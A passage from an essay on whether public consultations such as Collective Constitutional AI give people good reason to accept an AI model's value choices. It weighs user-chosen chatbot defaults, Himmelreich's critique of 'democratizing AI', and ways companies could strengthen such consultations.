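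In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail people who reasonably disagree with a model on a moral question, because none of these methods gives them a good reason to accept its answer. Suppose a hospice nurse thinks a chatbot should talk frankly about assisted dying with any adult who asks, but most participants in a consultation prefer it to change the subject. Their votes give her little reason to think she is mistaken, since the participants have no special insight into the ethics of dying. The votes also give her no political reason to give way, because she never had a vote and nobody she elected set up the consultation. Lafont similarly complains that citizens' assemblies expect everyone else to defer blindly.

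Companies could avoid some of these conflicts by letting people choose a chatbot's defaults. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several sets of defaults reflecting different values, so the nurse could have a frank chatbot and her neighbour a reticent one. This works when a reply mainly affects the person who asked for it, but not for tailored political messages, because the people they target have no say in the sender's settings.

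The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation is the right aim. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that it demands a lot of people's time and money, duplicates the work of existing institutions and can overlook important moral problems. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern technology more democratic. This is a strong argument against treating a company's survey as a substitute for regulation, because a legislature can compel a firm to obey and voters can remove the legislators, while survey participants can do neither. The argument is weaker against consultation on matters that laws are unlikely to cover. A parliament might forbid chatbots from posing as doctors, but it will not specify how warmly they should answer someone who is panicking about a presentation. The surveys also placed little burden on the public, since each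 involved about a thousand people and none of them had to go away for a weekend.

Without a company-run consultation, the company's staff would often decide those matters alone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* defends the exercise mainly as showing that a group of ordinary people could deliberately direct a model's behaviour. It also argues, much as Röttger and colleagues do for annotation guidelines, that written principles are easier for the public to examine than the usual training data. The participants noticed things that Anthropic's staff had missed, especially the needs of people with disabilities, and Anthropic changed Claude's constitution as a result.

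This defence is convincing as long as people don't give the consultation more credit than it deserves. If a regulator relaxed its scrutiny because a thousand people had been surveyed, or if users stopped objecting to a rule because they believed the public had chosen it, they would be worse off than if the company had openly made the decision itself.

Companies could strengthen consultations while keeping the final decision. OpenAI chose to explain some of its refusals after the survey. Before the next survey begins, it could promise to explain every refusal, as the lawmakers did who signed "contracts" with Brown's citizen panels. It could also let participants propose some of the questions, and pay an outside body to judge whether its explanations address what participants said.
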